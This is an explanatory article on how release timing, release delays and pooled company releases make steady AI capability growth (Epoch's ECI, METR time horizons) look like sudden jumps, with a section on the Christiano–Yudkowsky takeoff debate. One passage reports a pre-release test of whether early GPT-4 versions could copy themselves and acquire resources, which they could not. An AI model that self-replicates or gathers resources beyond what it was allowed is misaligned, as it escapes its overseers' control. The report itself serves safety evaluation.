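# Why steady AI progress can look like sudden jumps: release timing, version numbers and launch benchmarks

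## Capability trends, public releases and the dispute over sudden progress

AI companies improve their models through a long series of changes, most of which nobody outside the company sees. The public sees the results when a company releases a new model. How sudden the progress looks therefore depends partly on how often a person checks. Someone who tries the best available model once a year will find a large jump each time. A company engineer who tests internal versions every week may never notice a large jump from one week to the next.

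Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, combines each model's results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In its September 2026 data, the best model available in mid-June 2025, OpenAI's o3-pro, scores 147.5, and the best one a year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scores 162.5. The yearly visitor sees that 15-point gain all at once, while a person who tried every record-breaking model along the way saw it in eight steps, the largest of them 3.2 points. Since September 2024 the average pace has been 14 points a year, which would give the engineer a little over a quarter of a point each week. Epoch's table lists released models, so it cannot show whether weekly progress inside the companies was really that even.

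*Capability* is what a model can do when given a task. Researchers measure it with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A *release* is the moment a developer lets the public use a model, free or paid. The *public frontier* on a given date is the best capability score among the models released by then, and a *record-setting release* is one that raises it.

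The public frontier stays flat until someone releases a better model, so a graph of it over time always looks like a staircase. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top of the ECI for roughly a year after March 2023, while the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

### How researchers score capability

A single benchmark does not track progress well over years. Weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%, so it separates models only in the middle of its range, which they now pass through quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the ECI, which combines many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale that covers a wider range of ability.

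The method gives every model an unknown capability, C, and every benchmark an unknown difficulty, D, together with a slope, α, that sets how sharply scores rise as models improve. One formula connects them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the formula gives an expected score of 50%. ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of about 145. A model with an ECI of 140 should score about 25% on it, and a model with an ECI of 150 about 72%.

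A high score could come from a strong model or an easy benchmark, but the two can be separated when some models have been tested on more than one benchmark. Suppose models A and B were tested on one benchmark, and models B and C on another. B's two scores show how the benchmarks compare in difficulty, so A and C can be placed on the same scale even though they share no benchmark. Examiners have long used this approach, called item response theory, to compare students who sat different exams. A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for the values that best reproduce the recorded scores.

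The current index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds that a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, and that two models pin down the scale: Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The 15 points of the opening example are thus three quarters of the distance between those two. The calculation assumes that one number can stand for a model's ability, which is a simplification, but it uses no release dates, so nothing in it forces the scores to rise in a straight line. (Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which adds internal benchmarks and does not compare directly with the public index.)

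The scores are quite uncertain. Claude Fable 5's 90% range is 159.3 to 165.8, which includes the 161.7 scored by GPT-5.5 Pro, the model it displaced, so the last of the eight steps may not have been a real improvement. Scores also change when Epoch adds data and recalculates. The September table has GPT-4 at 126, while a dashboard by the visualisation group Globaia, built on a later edition, has GPT-4 at 122 and the frontier at 174. A gain calculated from scores in two different editions is therefore meaningless.

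The other widely used measure, the *time horizon*, is expressed in human working time and comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled professionals work through self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records their times, using estimates where it lacks reliable timings. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that chance is 50%.

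METR's estimate for GPT-5 was about 2 hours 17 minutes. This figure is often misread. It refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. GPT-5 also did not have an even chance of success on every task of that length. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR warns that its current tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours, a level the strongest models have reached.

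Ho and colleagues found that the capability of record-setting models rose along a roughly straight line. Capability also tracked the *logarithm* of the time horizon, accounting for about 85% of its variation, so each equal step up the capability scale went with multiplying the horizon by the same factor. By their fit, a typical year's gain multiplied the time horizon by 7.6, a doubling about every four months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a similar, more recent METR estimate of 129 days for models since 2023. The same progress therefore appears as a straight line on a chart of the ECI and as a steepening curve on a chart of the time horizon in hours. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses the logarithm of the time horizon for this reason.

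### Continuous and discontinuous progress

Progress is *continuous* if capability rises through the intermediate levels, so that a short enough interval brings only a small gain. It is *discontinuous* if capability jumps to a much higher level with no working systems in between. A chart of releases always has gaps because releases are separate events, so in practice researchers ask whether a new model is far above the trend set by earlier ones.

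Steady progress can be fast. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows from one hour to eight hours in a year and to 64 hours in two years, without any sudden jump.

People can also perceive a jump while the index keeps to its trend. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called AI agents "slop". Two months later, according to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he was calling them "alien tools". Karpathy later advised anyone who had formed a view earlier in the year to look again "as of December", because things had "changed fundamentally" (quoted in Dubach, *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*).

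Over roughly those weeks, the public frontier on the ECI rose 4.8 points, from 150.3 to 155.1, nearly twice the 2.5-point rise in Epoch's trend line. But the October score was about two points below the line and the December score was almost exactly on it, so the frontier had only caught up with its trend. This reading is tentative because two points is about the margin of error on a single score. The index also pools dozens of benchmarks, so it could miss a threshold in one skill, such as the point at which a coding agent makes so few mistakes that its user stops correcting it.

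### Christiano and Yudkowsky on takeoff

People who forecast AI have long argued about whether gradual technical gains can produce sudden effects. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the argument to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Hanson expected gradual change, like the Industrial Revolution, with each invention making the next one possible. In the best-known later version, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, debate "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from modest influence to transforming the world.

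Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so if many groups are competing for a valuable technology, somebody will build and use the slightly worse version first. Christiano therefore expected very powerful AI to arrive before incredibly powerful AI, and to have already changed a great deal by the time the latter is built. Christiano called this "slow takeoff" and proposed testing for it by whether the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The name is misleading, because doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with the usual 3% or so.

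Yudkowsky, who replied at length in 2021, agrees that every breakthrough has precursors but denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have close to 95% of the effect. In a nuclear pile, a chain reaction dies away if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, but keeps growing if the factor is 1.001. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of the human brain but have made no progress toward reaching the Moon. General intelligence may have a similar threshold, so the "slightly worse" system might precede the decisive one by only a month, or an hour. Even a longer interval might not show up in economic statistics, because regulation and slow adoption would limit the weaker system's effects.

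Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that AI developers, unlike evolution, are trying to make something useful, so if generality is valuable they will pursue it early, while it still works badly. Yudkowsky replies that this difference doesn't matter, because the human case proves that a small change in design can hugely increase what a mind can do, and an AI project could come across such a change too.

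The disagreement is thus about whether general intelligence has a threshold, and whether competition would fill the range of capabilities below it with useful products. Christiano would predict a smooth ECI trend. That trend is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than it looks, because a trend among systems below a threshold gives little information about what happens above it.

Historical cases have not settled the dispute either, since each side can use the same ones. Yudkowsky points out that the Wright brothers had no earlier prototypes that flew 80% slower. People who expect gradual progress reply that hardly anyone was working on flight, so a small team could make several of the needed advances quickly, which is much harder in a crowded and well-funded field. They mostly accept that nuclear weapons were a true discontinuity, made unavoidable by the physics of fission, and ask for an equally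 specific reason to expect one in AI. Yudkowsky's examples include AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that broke the trend in computer Go with, he says, very little new technology.

If AI progress is continuous, weaker systems give developers and governments some practice before stronger ones arrive, whereas a discontinuity would leave less warning. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to picture artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a discontinuous moment, but now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. The older view led it to treat the systems of the day with outsized caution and at first to withhold its language model GPT-2. OpenAI now favours releasing systems step by step, so that it can learn from each one and society has time to adapt.

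In *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”*, MIRI asks what "continuous" means here and calls OpenAI's message about pace confusing. The complaint is fair, because progress can be continuous and still leave too little time to adapt. If time horizons double every 129 days, they will be about fifty times as long by the time a law that takes two years to draft and pass comes into force.

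### Capability that exists, capability in use and capability on record

All of these arguments concern the capability that exists, including models that a developer has finished but not yet released. Most of the available evidence covers only publicly released models. Epoch AI notes that in the spring of 2026, partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing were using a model called Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before its public release. During that time, the model's capability had practical effects but was not reflected in the public frontier.

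The AI available to the public also varies from person to person. The programmer Simon Willison observed that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than OpenAI's best. When a user asked for its knowledge cutoff, it gave April 2024. At the same time, OpenAI's top paid coding model could work for an hour and restructure an entire code base. Two OpenAI customers could therefore use its products on the same day and form opposite opinions of AI.

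Reported capability depends on who has measured which models, and when. METR cautions that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. An evaluation takes at least a week or two, METR may publish the results well after that, and it does not evaluate every release. Its page lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a time horizon. Published figures can also change. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours. The model did not change, but Metavert reports that the estimate is now about 12 hours, after METR corrected a mistake in its analysis.

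## How the spacing of releases turns steady gains into steps

The public frontier climbs in steps even if capability rises at a constant rate and a developer releases each model as soon as it is ready. A step that appears only because people observe a steady trend at a few points is a *sampling artifact*. Its size depends on the rate of progress and the *release gap*, the time between consecutive releases.

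### The size of a step

If b is the rate of progress and a is the score at the start, capability at time t is

C(t) = a + bt

Two models that come out a gap g apart then differ by

step = b × g

At the ECI's recent pace of about 14 points a year, a developer that releases once a year improves in steps of 14 points, one that releases quarterly in steps of 3.5, and one that releases monthly in steps of about 1.2, although all three are improving equally fast.

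On release day the public has the best model in existence. After that, the developer's unreleased work pulls ahead at rate b while the public frontier stays where it is, so just before the next release the public trails by the full step, bg. Averaged over the gap, the shortfall is half that. (A developer that holds a finished model back adds to the shortfall, and any change in how long it holds models back changes the steps too.)

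When the gaps are unequal, the average shortfall depends on more than the average gap. On a chart, the shortfall during one gap is a triangle with base g and height bg, so its area is bg²/2. Adding up all the triangles and dividing by the total time gives

average shortfall = b × E[g²] / (2 × E[g])

where E means the average over all the gaps. Because the formula squares each gap, the long ones weigh more. Take two developers that both release every six months on average, at 14 points a year. If the first sticks to exact six-month gaps, its public trails by 3.5 points on average. If the second alternates between gaps of one month and eleven months, its public trails by 5.9. Anyone who has waited for irregular buses knows the reason: eleven days out of twelve fall inside the long gaps, so a person who checks on a random day will probably land in one.

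The record-setting releases between September 2024 and June 2026 came 53 days apart on average, with gaps from 16 to 104 days. If progress had been perfectly steady, publicly available models would have trailed it by an average of about 32 days, or 1.2 ECI points. Spacing the releases evenly would have reduced that lag only to 26 days, or 1.0 point.

The time horizon needs a different formula because it grows by multiplication. If it doubles every d months, then a gap of g months multiplies it by

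2^(g/d)

If time horizons double every four months, each release improves on the last by 8× when releases are yearly, about 2.8× when they are half-yearly, about 1.7× when quarterly and about 1.2× when monthly. Measured in hours, the steps also keep growing. Starting from a one-hour time horizon, four quarterly releases would reach 1.7, 2.8, 4.8 and 8 hours. The first adds about 40 minutes and the fourth more than three hours, so each release looks like the biggest jump yet even though the doubling time stays the same.

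Five ECI points equal roughly one doubling of the time horizon, based on the ratio that Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* gives for when the index launched.

### From o1 to GPT-5.2 Pro

OpenAI released o1 on 17 December 2024 and GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December 2025. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, they score 142.67 and 155.07. Someone who tried o1 when it came out, then ignored AI until GPT-5.2 Pro, would have seen a single jump of 12.4 points. By the five-point rule, that corresponds to a time horizon more than five times as long.

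People who followed every record-setting release saw the same gain in seven steps. The largest was about 2.8 points, which corresponds to a time horizon about one and a half times as long. Steady progress at 14 points a year would have produced 13.8 points over the same 359 days, so the 12.4-point jump doesn't require anything unusual to have happened during the year.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had a milder version of this experience. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) describes going on paternity leave in November 2025 and returning in late February to find that some colleagues no longer wrote code themselves, but gave the work to Claude Opus 4.6 and checked what it produced. Clark had tried the model at home and knew it was good, but hadn't realised how much it had changed the company. Between the start of November and his return, Anthropic's best ECI score rose from 146.9 to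 155.0, in two steps. The higher scores only partly explain Clark's surprise, which was at the change in how people worked.

### How much of each step spacing explains

The same calculation works for every record-setting release from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. Below, the expected step is 14 points a year multiplied by the gap between releases, and the leftover is the observed step minus the expected one. The scores and 90% ranges come from Epoch AI, which fixes GPT-5's score at 150.

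| Release | Date | ECI | 90% range | Gap (days) | Observed step | Expected step | Leftover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.64 | 132.97–138.02 | – | – | – | – |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.67 | 140.92–143.72 | 96 | 6.03 | 3.68 | +2.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.63 | 142.62–147.29 | 104 | 1.96 | 3.99 | −2.03 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.06 | 145.34–148.51 | 16 | 2.43 | 0.61 | +1.82 |
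| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.51 | 145.97–151.30 | 55 | 0.45 | 2.11 | −1.66 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.00 | fixed | 58 | 2.49 | 2.22 | +0.27 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.29 | 148.88–152.47 | 61 | 0.29 | 2.34 | −2.05 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.06 | 151.28–155.05 | 42 | 2.77 | 1.61 | +1.16 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.07 | 153.04–157.24 | 23 | 2.01 | 0.88 | +1.13 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.22 | 153.70–159.65 | 56 | 1.15 | 2.15 | −1.00 |
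| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.55 | 156.10–161.24 | 28 | 2.33 | 1.07 | +1.26 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.71 | 158.95–164.88 | 49 | 3.16 | 1.88 | +1.28 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.48 | 159.33–165.76 | 47 | 0.77 | 1.80 | −1.03 |

The average observed step is 2.2 points and the average expected step is 2.0. They were bound to be close, since Epoch AI calculated the 14-point rate from these same releases.

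Spacing is much worse at explaining which steps are large. GPT-5's step is almost exactly what its gap predicts, but the others differ from their predictions by 1 to 2.5 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro came after the longest gap, yet its step was smaller than that of o3, which followed 16 days later. Over all twelve steps, the correlation between gap length and step size is only 0.28, and without o1 it is slightly negative.

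Much of this scatter could be measurement error. If the errors in two neighbouring scores are independent, their ranges can be combined into a 90% range for the step between them. The expected step falls inside that range for eleven of the twelve releases, though only just for GPT-5 Pro. The exception is o1, whose range runs from about 3.8 to 9.8 points, slightly above the expected 3.7. Chance alone would produce about one miss in twelve. But the scores share many benchmarks, and shared errors would cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. The true ranges for the steps may therefore be narrower, in which case some of the scatter would reflect real differences between models.

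The leftovers also tend to switch sign from one step to the next, doing so nine times out of a possible eleven. This happens when models score above or below a steady trend line. A model that scores high, whether through error or because it really is ahead of the trend, makes its own step look large and the next one look small. On 17 December 2024, o1 was about 1.6 points above Epoch's trend line, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was later slightly below it. Together, these two gaps account for almost all of Gemini's missing two points.

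The link between spacing and step size is clearer over longer gaps, because the expected step grows with the gap while the error in each score does not. Someone who tried only o1, o3-pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Fable 5, each released about six months after the last, would have seen steps of 4.8, 7.6 and 7.4 points. Steady progress over those gaps would have produced steps of 6.7, 7.1 and 6.9 points. Spacing therefore explains most of the jump between models released six months apart, but a two-point difference between models released a month apart could easily be noise.

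But a long gap does not guarantee a big step. GPT-4 led for 352 days, then Claude 3 Opus beat it by only 0.3 points. Epoch AI estimates that models improved by 6 points a year before the first "reasoning" models, such as o1. At that rate, the step would have been 5.8 points. But GPT-4 was about three points above the trend line and Claude 3 Opus was nearly three points below it, which cancelled almost all of the expected gain.

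### Following one company or all of them

These steps all come from a frontier that pools every developer's models. If n equally good companies each release a model every g months and space their releases evenly, the public gets a new model every g/n months and the pooled steps shrink to bg/n, while each company's own steps are still bg. Three companies on six-month schedules would produce pooled steps of 2.3 points, but a customer who used only one company's models would see steps of 7 points.

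Real companies do not take turns so neatly. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day, so the second release did not shorten the wait. A company that always trails the leader never raises the public frontier. Of the thirteen record-setting models above, ten are OpenAI's, two are Google's and one is Anthropic's, so pooling has broken up the steps less than you would expect from the number of companies. Still, without Gemini 3 Pro, the frontier would have risen 4.8 points in a single step, from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.2 Pro.

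The steps within one company can be far larger than those on the public frontier. These four examples also use Epoch AI's scores, and compare each model with the same company's best earlier model.

| Company | From | To | Gap (days) | Company's own step | Expected step | Rise in public frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 69 | 8.44 | 2.65 | 1.96 |
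| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro | 166 | 7.22 | 6.37 | 2.77 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | Muse Spark | 367 | 19.53 | 14.08 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | 12 | 4.75 | 0.46 | 0.77 |

Gemini 3 Pro's apparent jump was almost entirely an effect of release timing. Someone who used only Google's models saw a rise of more than seven points, but steady progress over the 166-day wait accounts for 6.4 of them.

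The other three need a further explanation. Google was well behind the leaders in early 2025 and caught up in ten weeks, more than three times as fast as spacing predicts. The 90% ranges of the two models do not overlap, so measurement error is unlikely to explain the gain. Meta's very large step came mostly from a year-long wait, but the company also narrowed its gap to the trend from about 12 points to about 7. Muse Spark was still some way behind OpenAI's best model.

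Spacing explains almost nothing in Anthropic's case, because Claude Fable 5 came only 12 days after Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, calling Fable 5 "the biggest step up I've felt in our models since Opus 4.5". On the frontier pooled across companies, it was one of the smallest steps of the period. Both descriptions can be right, since Cherny was comparing Fable 5 with Anthropic's earlier models, while the pooled frontier already included GPT-5.5 Pro.

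Pooling therefore reduces the sampling artifact, but it also hides real jumps by companies that were catching up. The public frontier can be smooth even when progress inside each company is very uneven.

The comparison that matters depends on which model a person used before. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol. Switching to Astra was a gain of four points for someone who had used Sol and two points for someone who had used Fable 5.1.

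### How release schedules changed from 2023 to 2026

Companies now release models much more often. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counted 67 flagship models that seven developers released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average gaps between releases, in days, fell as follows.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven developers together | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
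| Anthropic | – | 116 | 55 | 29 |
| OpenAI | – | 103 | 52 | 35 |

Segreto points out that the first row exaggerates the change because more companies now release models. Their combined releases can look almost daily even though no single company releases nearly that often. But Anthropic and OpenAI each sped up too. At 14 points a year, Anthropic's 116-day gap in 2024 would produce a typical step of 4.4 points, while its 29-day gap in 2026 would produce a step of 1.1 points, which is within the index's margin of error.

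Segreto attributes some of the latest halving to developers spreading the same progress over more releases. They now release intermediate versions instead of saving everything for an annual flagship, a change they can make only once.

The figures depend heavily on what counts as a release. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) leaves out minor updates and gives yearly rates of six major releases for Anthropic and five for OpenAI in mid-2026. The average gaps are therefore 61 and 73 days, about twice as long as Segreto's. Both counts show Anthropic and OpenAI releasing models more frequently. Both also state that Meta had released no frontier model since Llama 4 in April 2025, but Epoch AI lists Muse Spark in April 2026, so neither is a complete record of what people could use.

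Record-setting releases have become only a little more frequent. There were six in 2024 and seven in 2025 by Epoch AI's scores, while flagship releases doubled from 12 to 24 by Segreto's count. The first half of 2026 had 23 flagship releases but only four records. Most of the additional models did not advance the public frontier, so they did little to make its steps smaller.

Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026), for example, reports that Google released these faster, cheaper models while its flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, missed a promised June launch and was still unreleased in early September. Three of the four appear in Epoch AI's table, with scores between 154.1 and 157.1, when the record was already above 161. Google told investors in July that it would move to almost monthly releases, according to Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*.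 By November, Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, described Gemini 4 Neon as a further speed-up in Google's release schedule and a small gain in capability.

A faster release schedule doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. SwiftAlerts counted releases to test a suggestion by the AI commentator Ethan Mollick that companies whose AI helps to build its successors can be expected to release products faster. The data fitted his suggestion for Anthropic and OpenAI, but SwiftAlerts concedes that more funding, better management or a decision to release more often would produce the same pattern.

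More frequent releases can make the public frontier rise faster for a while, even if the underlying rate of progress stays the same. If a single developer improves by a steady 14 points a year and switches from yearly to monthly releases, the average gap between its capability and its best public model shrinks from 7 points to about 0.6. The public frontier therefore gains about 6.4 points more than capability does during the switch, and the extra growth stops once the new schedule has settled. For this reason, Epoch AI repeated its formal tests for a change in trend on a version of the data that joins successive records with straight lines, and its main conclusions held.

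### What two points cannot show

Joining records with straight lines corrects for the release schedule, but it assumes that progress between releases was gradual. The scores at the two ends of a gap cannot confirm this. Between o1-mini and o1, the frontier rose by 6.0 points in 96 days. A steady gain of 0.44 points a week would produce those two scores, but so would three months of no progress followed by a six-point gain in the final week.

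More frequent records limit how large a hidden leap could have been. If capability never falls, and each record-setting model is the best that exists on its release day, no leap can be larger than the step that contains it. The scores of o1 and GPT-5.2 Pro alone would allow a single sudden leap of 12.4 points during the year between them. The seven steps over that year lower the limit to about 2.8 points, though measurement error could add another two or three.

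Releases that set no record are less useful for telling whether progress was steady. In the 104 days between o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the public also received DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of which scored below o1. Their scores show how far those three developers had got, but not when Google passed o1 or whether its 8.4-point gain came steadily or all at once. Finding that out would require scores for the unfinished versions of Gemini that Google trained along the way.

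## The delay between finishing a model and releasing it

The step formula assumes that a developer releases each model as soon as it is ready. In practice, developers spend weeks or months testing a finished model, adding safeguards and preparing to serve it to customers. If this delay stays constant, the time between releases still predicts the size of each step. If the delay changes, steady progress can look like an acceleration or a stall.

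Suppose a developer finishes model i and releases it after a delay Lᵢ. The model's capability depends on when the developer finished it, which is the release date minus the delay. The step between two releases therefore depends on the time between the two completion dates:

step at release i = b × [gap − (Lᵢ − Lᵢ₋₁)]

As before, b is the rate of progress, and Lᵢ₋₁ is the delay of the previous model. If every model has the same delay L, the delays cancel and each step is b × gap. The whole staircase moves later by L, so the public is always an extra bL points behind. At 14 points a year, that is 2.3 points for a two-month delay and 8.2 for a seven-month delay, but the staircase climbs at the same rate in both cases.

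The table shows what happens to two releases six months apart when the true pace is 14 points a year throughout.

| Delay of earlier model | Delay of later model | Progress between completions | Step | Apparent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 6 months | 7.0 | 14 |
| 7 months | 2 months | 11 months | 12.8 | 26 |
| 2 months | 7 months | 1 month | 1.2 | 2 |

In the middle row, the developer might finish one model in January and release it in August, then finish the next in December and release it in February. Eleven months of work reach the public within six, and progress seems to have nearly doubled in speed. In the bottom row, the developer finishes one model in January and releases it in March, then finishes the next in February but holds it until September. Progress seems to have almost stopped. (If the delay grows by more than the gap, the formula gives a negative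 step, because the developer has released its models out of order.)

Holding a finished model back for an extra month delays its improvement over the previous model but doesn't change the size of that improvement. The month adds equally to the gap between the two releases and to the delay between finishing the model and releasing it. If the next model is still released on schedule, the gap before it is a month shorter, so a chart of the releases shows slow progress followed by fast progress.

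Shrinking delays can make progress look faster than it is, but only by a limited amount. Over a series of releases, the total effect depends only on the first and last delays. Since a delay cannot fall below zero, a developer that starts with a seven-month delay can gain at most seven months of apparent extra progress, however many models it releases. Shorter delays therefore cannot explain most of the speed-up since September 2024. The frontier rose 25.8 points in the 21 months from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. At the earlier pace of 6 points a year, that rise would have taken more than four years, so delays would have had to shrink by about two and a half years to explain the difference.

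### GPT-4 from August 2022 to March 2023

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* states that the model finished training in August 2022. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, about seven months later. In the meantime, the company recruited more than 50 outside experts to probe the model for dangerous behaviour, and retrained it using what they found. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources without help, and found that they could not. OpenAI was still testing the launch version on 10 March, four days before the release.

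Much of what impressed people about GPT-4 in March 2023 probably already existed in August 2022. Developers first *pretrain* a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, then adjust its behaviour in *post-training*, partly by rewarding the kinds of answers that human raters prefer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) finds that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, on average, before and after this human-feedback training. But post-training did improve other abilities. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from about 30% for an earlier version to about 60%. According to the system card, the final model also solved some problems better than the versions the Alignment Research Center had tested.

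Moving only GPT-4 back to August 2022, to show when its capability arrived, would distort the chart in a new way. Epoch AI's trend data begin with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, in March 2022, a year before GPT-4's release. GPT-4 scores 13.2 points higher than GPT-3.5, if we use the June 2023 version's score of 113.0 in place of the original's. By release dates, that is a gain of 13 points a year. With only GPT-4 redated, the same gain takes five months, which is a rate of 32 points a year.

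The true pace depends on how long GPT-3.5 waited too.

| GPT-3.5's assumed delay | Time between completions | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 months | 32 |
| 3 months | 8 months | 20 |
| 7 months | 12 months | 13 |

If both models were released seven months after they were finished, the release dates give the right slope. In its March 2023 launch post, OpenAI wrote that it had trained GPT-3.5 "a year ago". This suggests a shorter delay for GPT-3.5, which would mean the release dates made progress look slower than it was. But "a year ago" is too vague to show which row is correct, and both scores have ranges of about ten points.

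Moving GPT-4 back to August 2022 while leaving Claude 3.5 Sonnet at June 2024 also lowers the pace between them, from 3.0 points a year to 2.1. Any correction for release delay therefore has to cover every model on the chart.

OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Most people first encountered GPT-3.5 through ChatGPT, much later than March 2022, so progress seemed extraordinarily fast to them when GPT-4 followed only 15 weeks after the launch.

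### When is a model finished?

OpenAI kept adjusting GPT-4 until shortly before its release, so "finished training" in August most naturally means the end of pretraining. Buck reads it the same way in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research. But the pretrained model was hard to use. It needed careful prompting even to answer a question, and OpenAI's outside experts struggled to test it. If "finished" instead means the end of post-training, the delay before GPT-4's release could have been as short as four days.

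A third possible date is the model's first use inside the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview dates this to 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced the model. But staff began with an early version, and most of the card's test results come from the final one. An unreleased model also isn't necessarily in internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) reserves "internally deployed" for models that do privileged work within a company, such as AI research or generating training data. A company could do much of that work with an unfinished model while a finished one sits unused.

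The model offered under a given name can also change after release. OpenAI's "gpt-4" service for software developers automatically moved customers to newer versions unless they requested the March one. Epoch AI gives the March version 126.2 points and the June version 121.9, though the ranges for the two scores overlap.

The best completion date to use in the formula is the day when the developer's best internal model first matched the one it later released. Finding that date requires scores for internal versions. Without them, the safest choice is to use the same milestone for every model, because an error that is the same for each model cancels, as a constant delay does. Mixing milestones can create a false trend. For example, GPT-4's public release came seven months after pretraining ended, while Mythos Preview's limited release came six weeks after its first internal use. Some of that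 difference comes from the change of milestone, and some from comparing a public release with a limited one.

### A jump in capability and a jump in access

A jump in capability is a sudden improvement in a developer's best model, while a jump in access happens when people suddenly get to use a model that already existed. OpenAI's staff were already using GPT-4 for programming, customer support and sales before its release, so the release changed little for them. But the model available to ChatGPT's paying users improved by about 13 points in a day.

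People outside the company see a real jump in access even if capability rose smoothly. Businesses cannot reorganise their work around a model, and criminals cannot misuse it, until they have access to it. thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos* that selling that model to anyone with a credit card would have given attackers previously unknown flaws in almost all important software. Anthropic greatly reduced the danger by not doing so, even though the model was just as capable.

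The models available to the public did improve suddenly when GPT-4 was released, but that doesn't mean research had suddenly sped up. The release date is useful to a teacher deciding how to set homework, because that is when students can start using the model. A forecaster estimating the pace of research needs to know when the developer finished it.

People can also lose access to a model after its release. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 after its launch in June 2026 and later restored it. During the suspension, the public frontier stayed at 162.5 points because it includes every model released so far, but the best model people could use was GPT-5.5 Pro, at 161.7.

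### The case for gradual release

OpenAI's step-by-step approach to releases, known as *iterative deployment*, keeps jumps in access small. It gives people time to adapt and lets OpenAI apply what it learns from public use to the next model.

GPT-4 provides some evidence of this learning. OpenAI trained it partly on ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false, and on real requests, used with consent, that helped teach it what to refuse. It could do this because it launched ChatGPT during GPT-4's seven-month delay. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model on an internal test of avoiding false statements, but the system card does not separate the effect of the user data from that of a stronger model.

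OpenAI also released GPT-4 in stages, so access to the same model grew in separate jumps. Paying ChatGPT users got it first, with a usage cap, while software developers joined a waiting list. OpenAI gave a single partner company access to the model's ability to interpret images, for testing.

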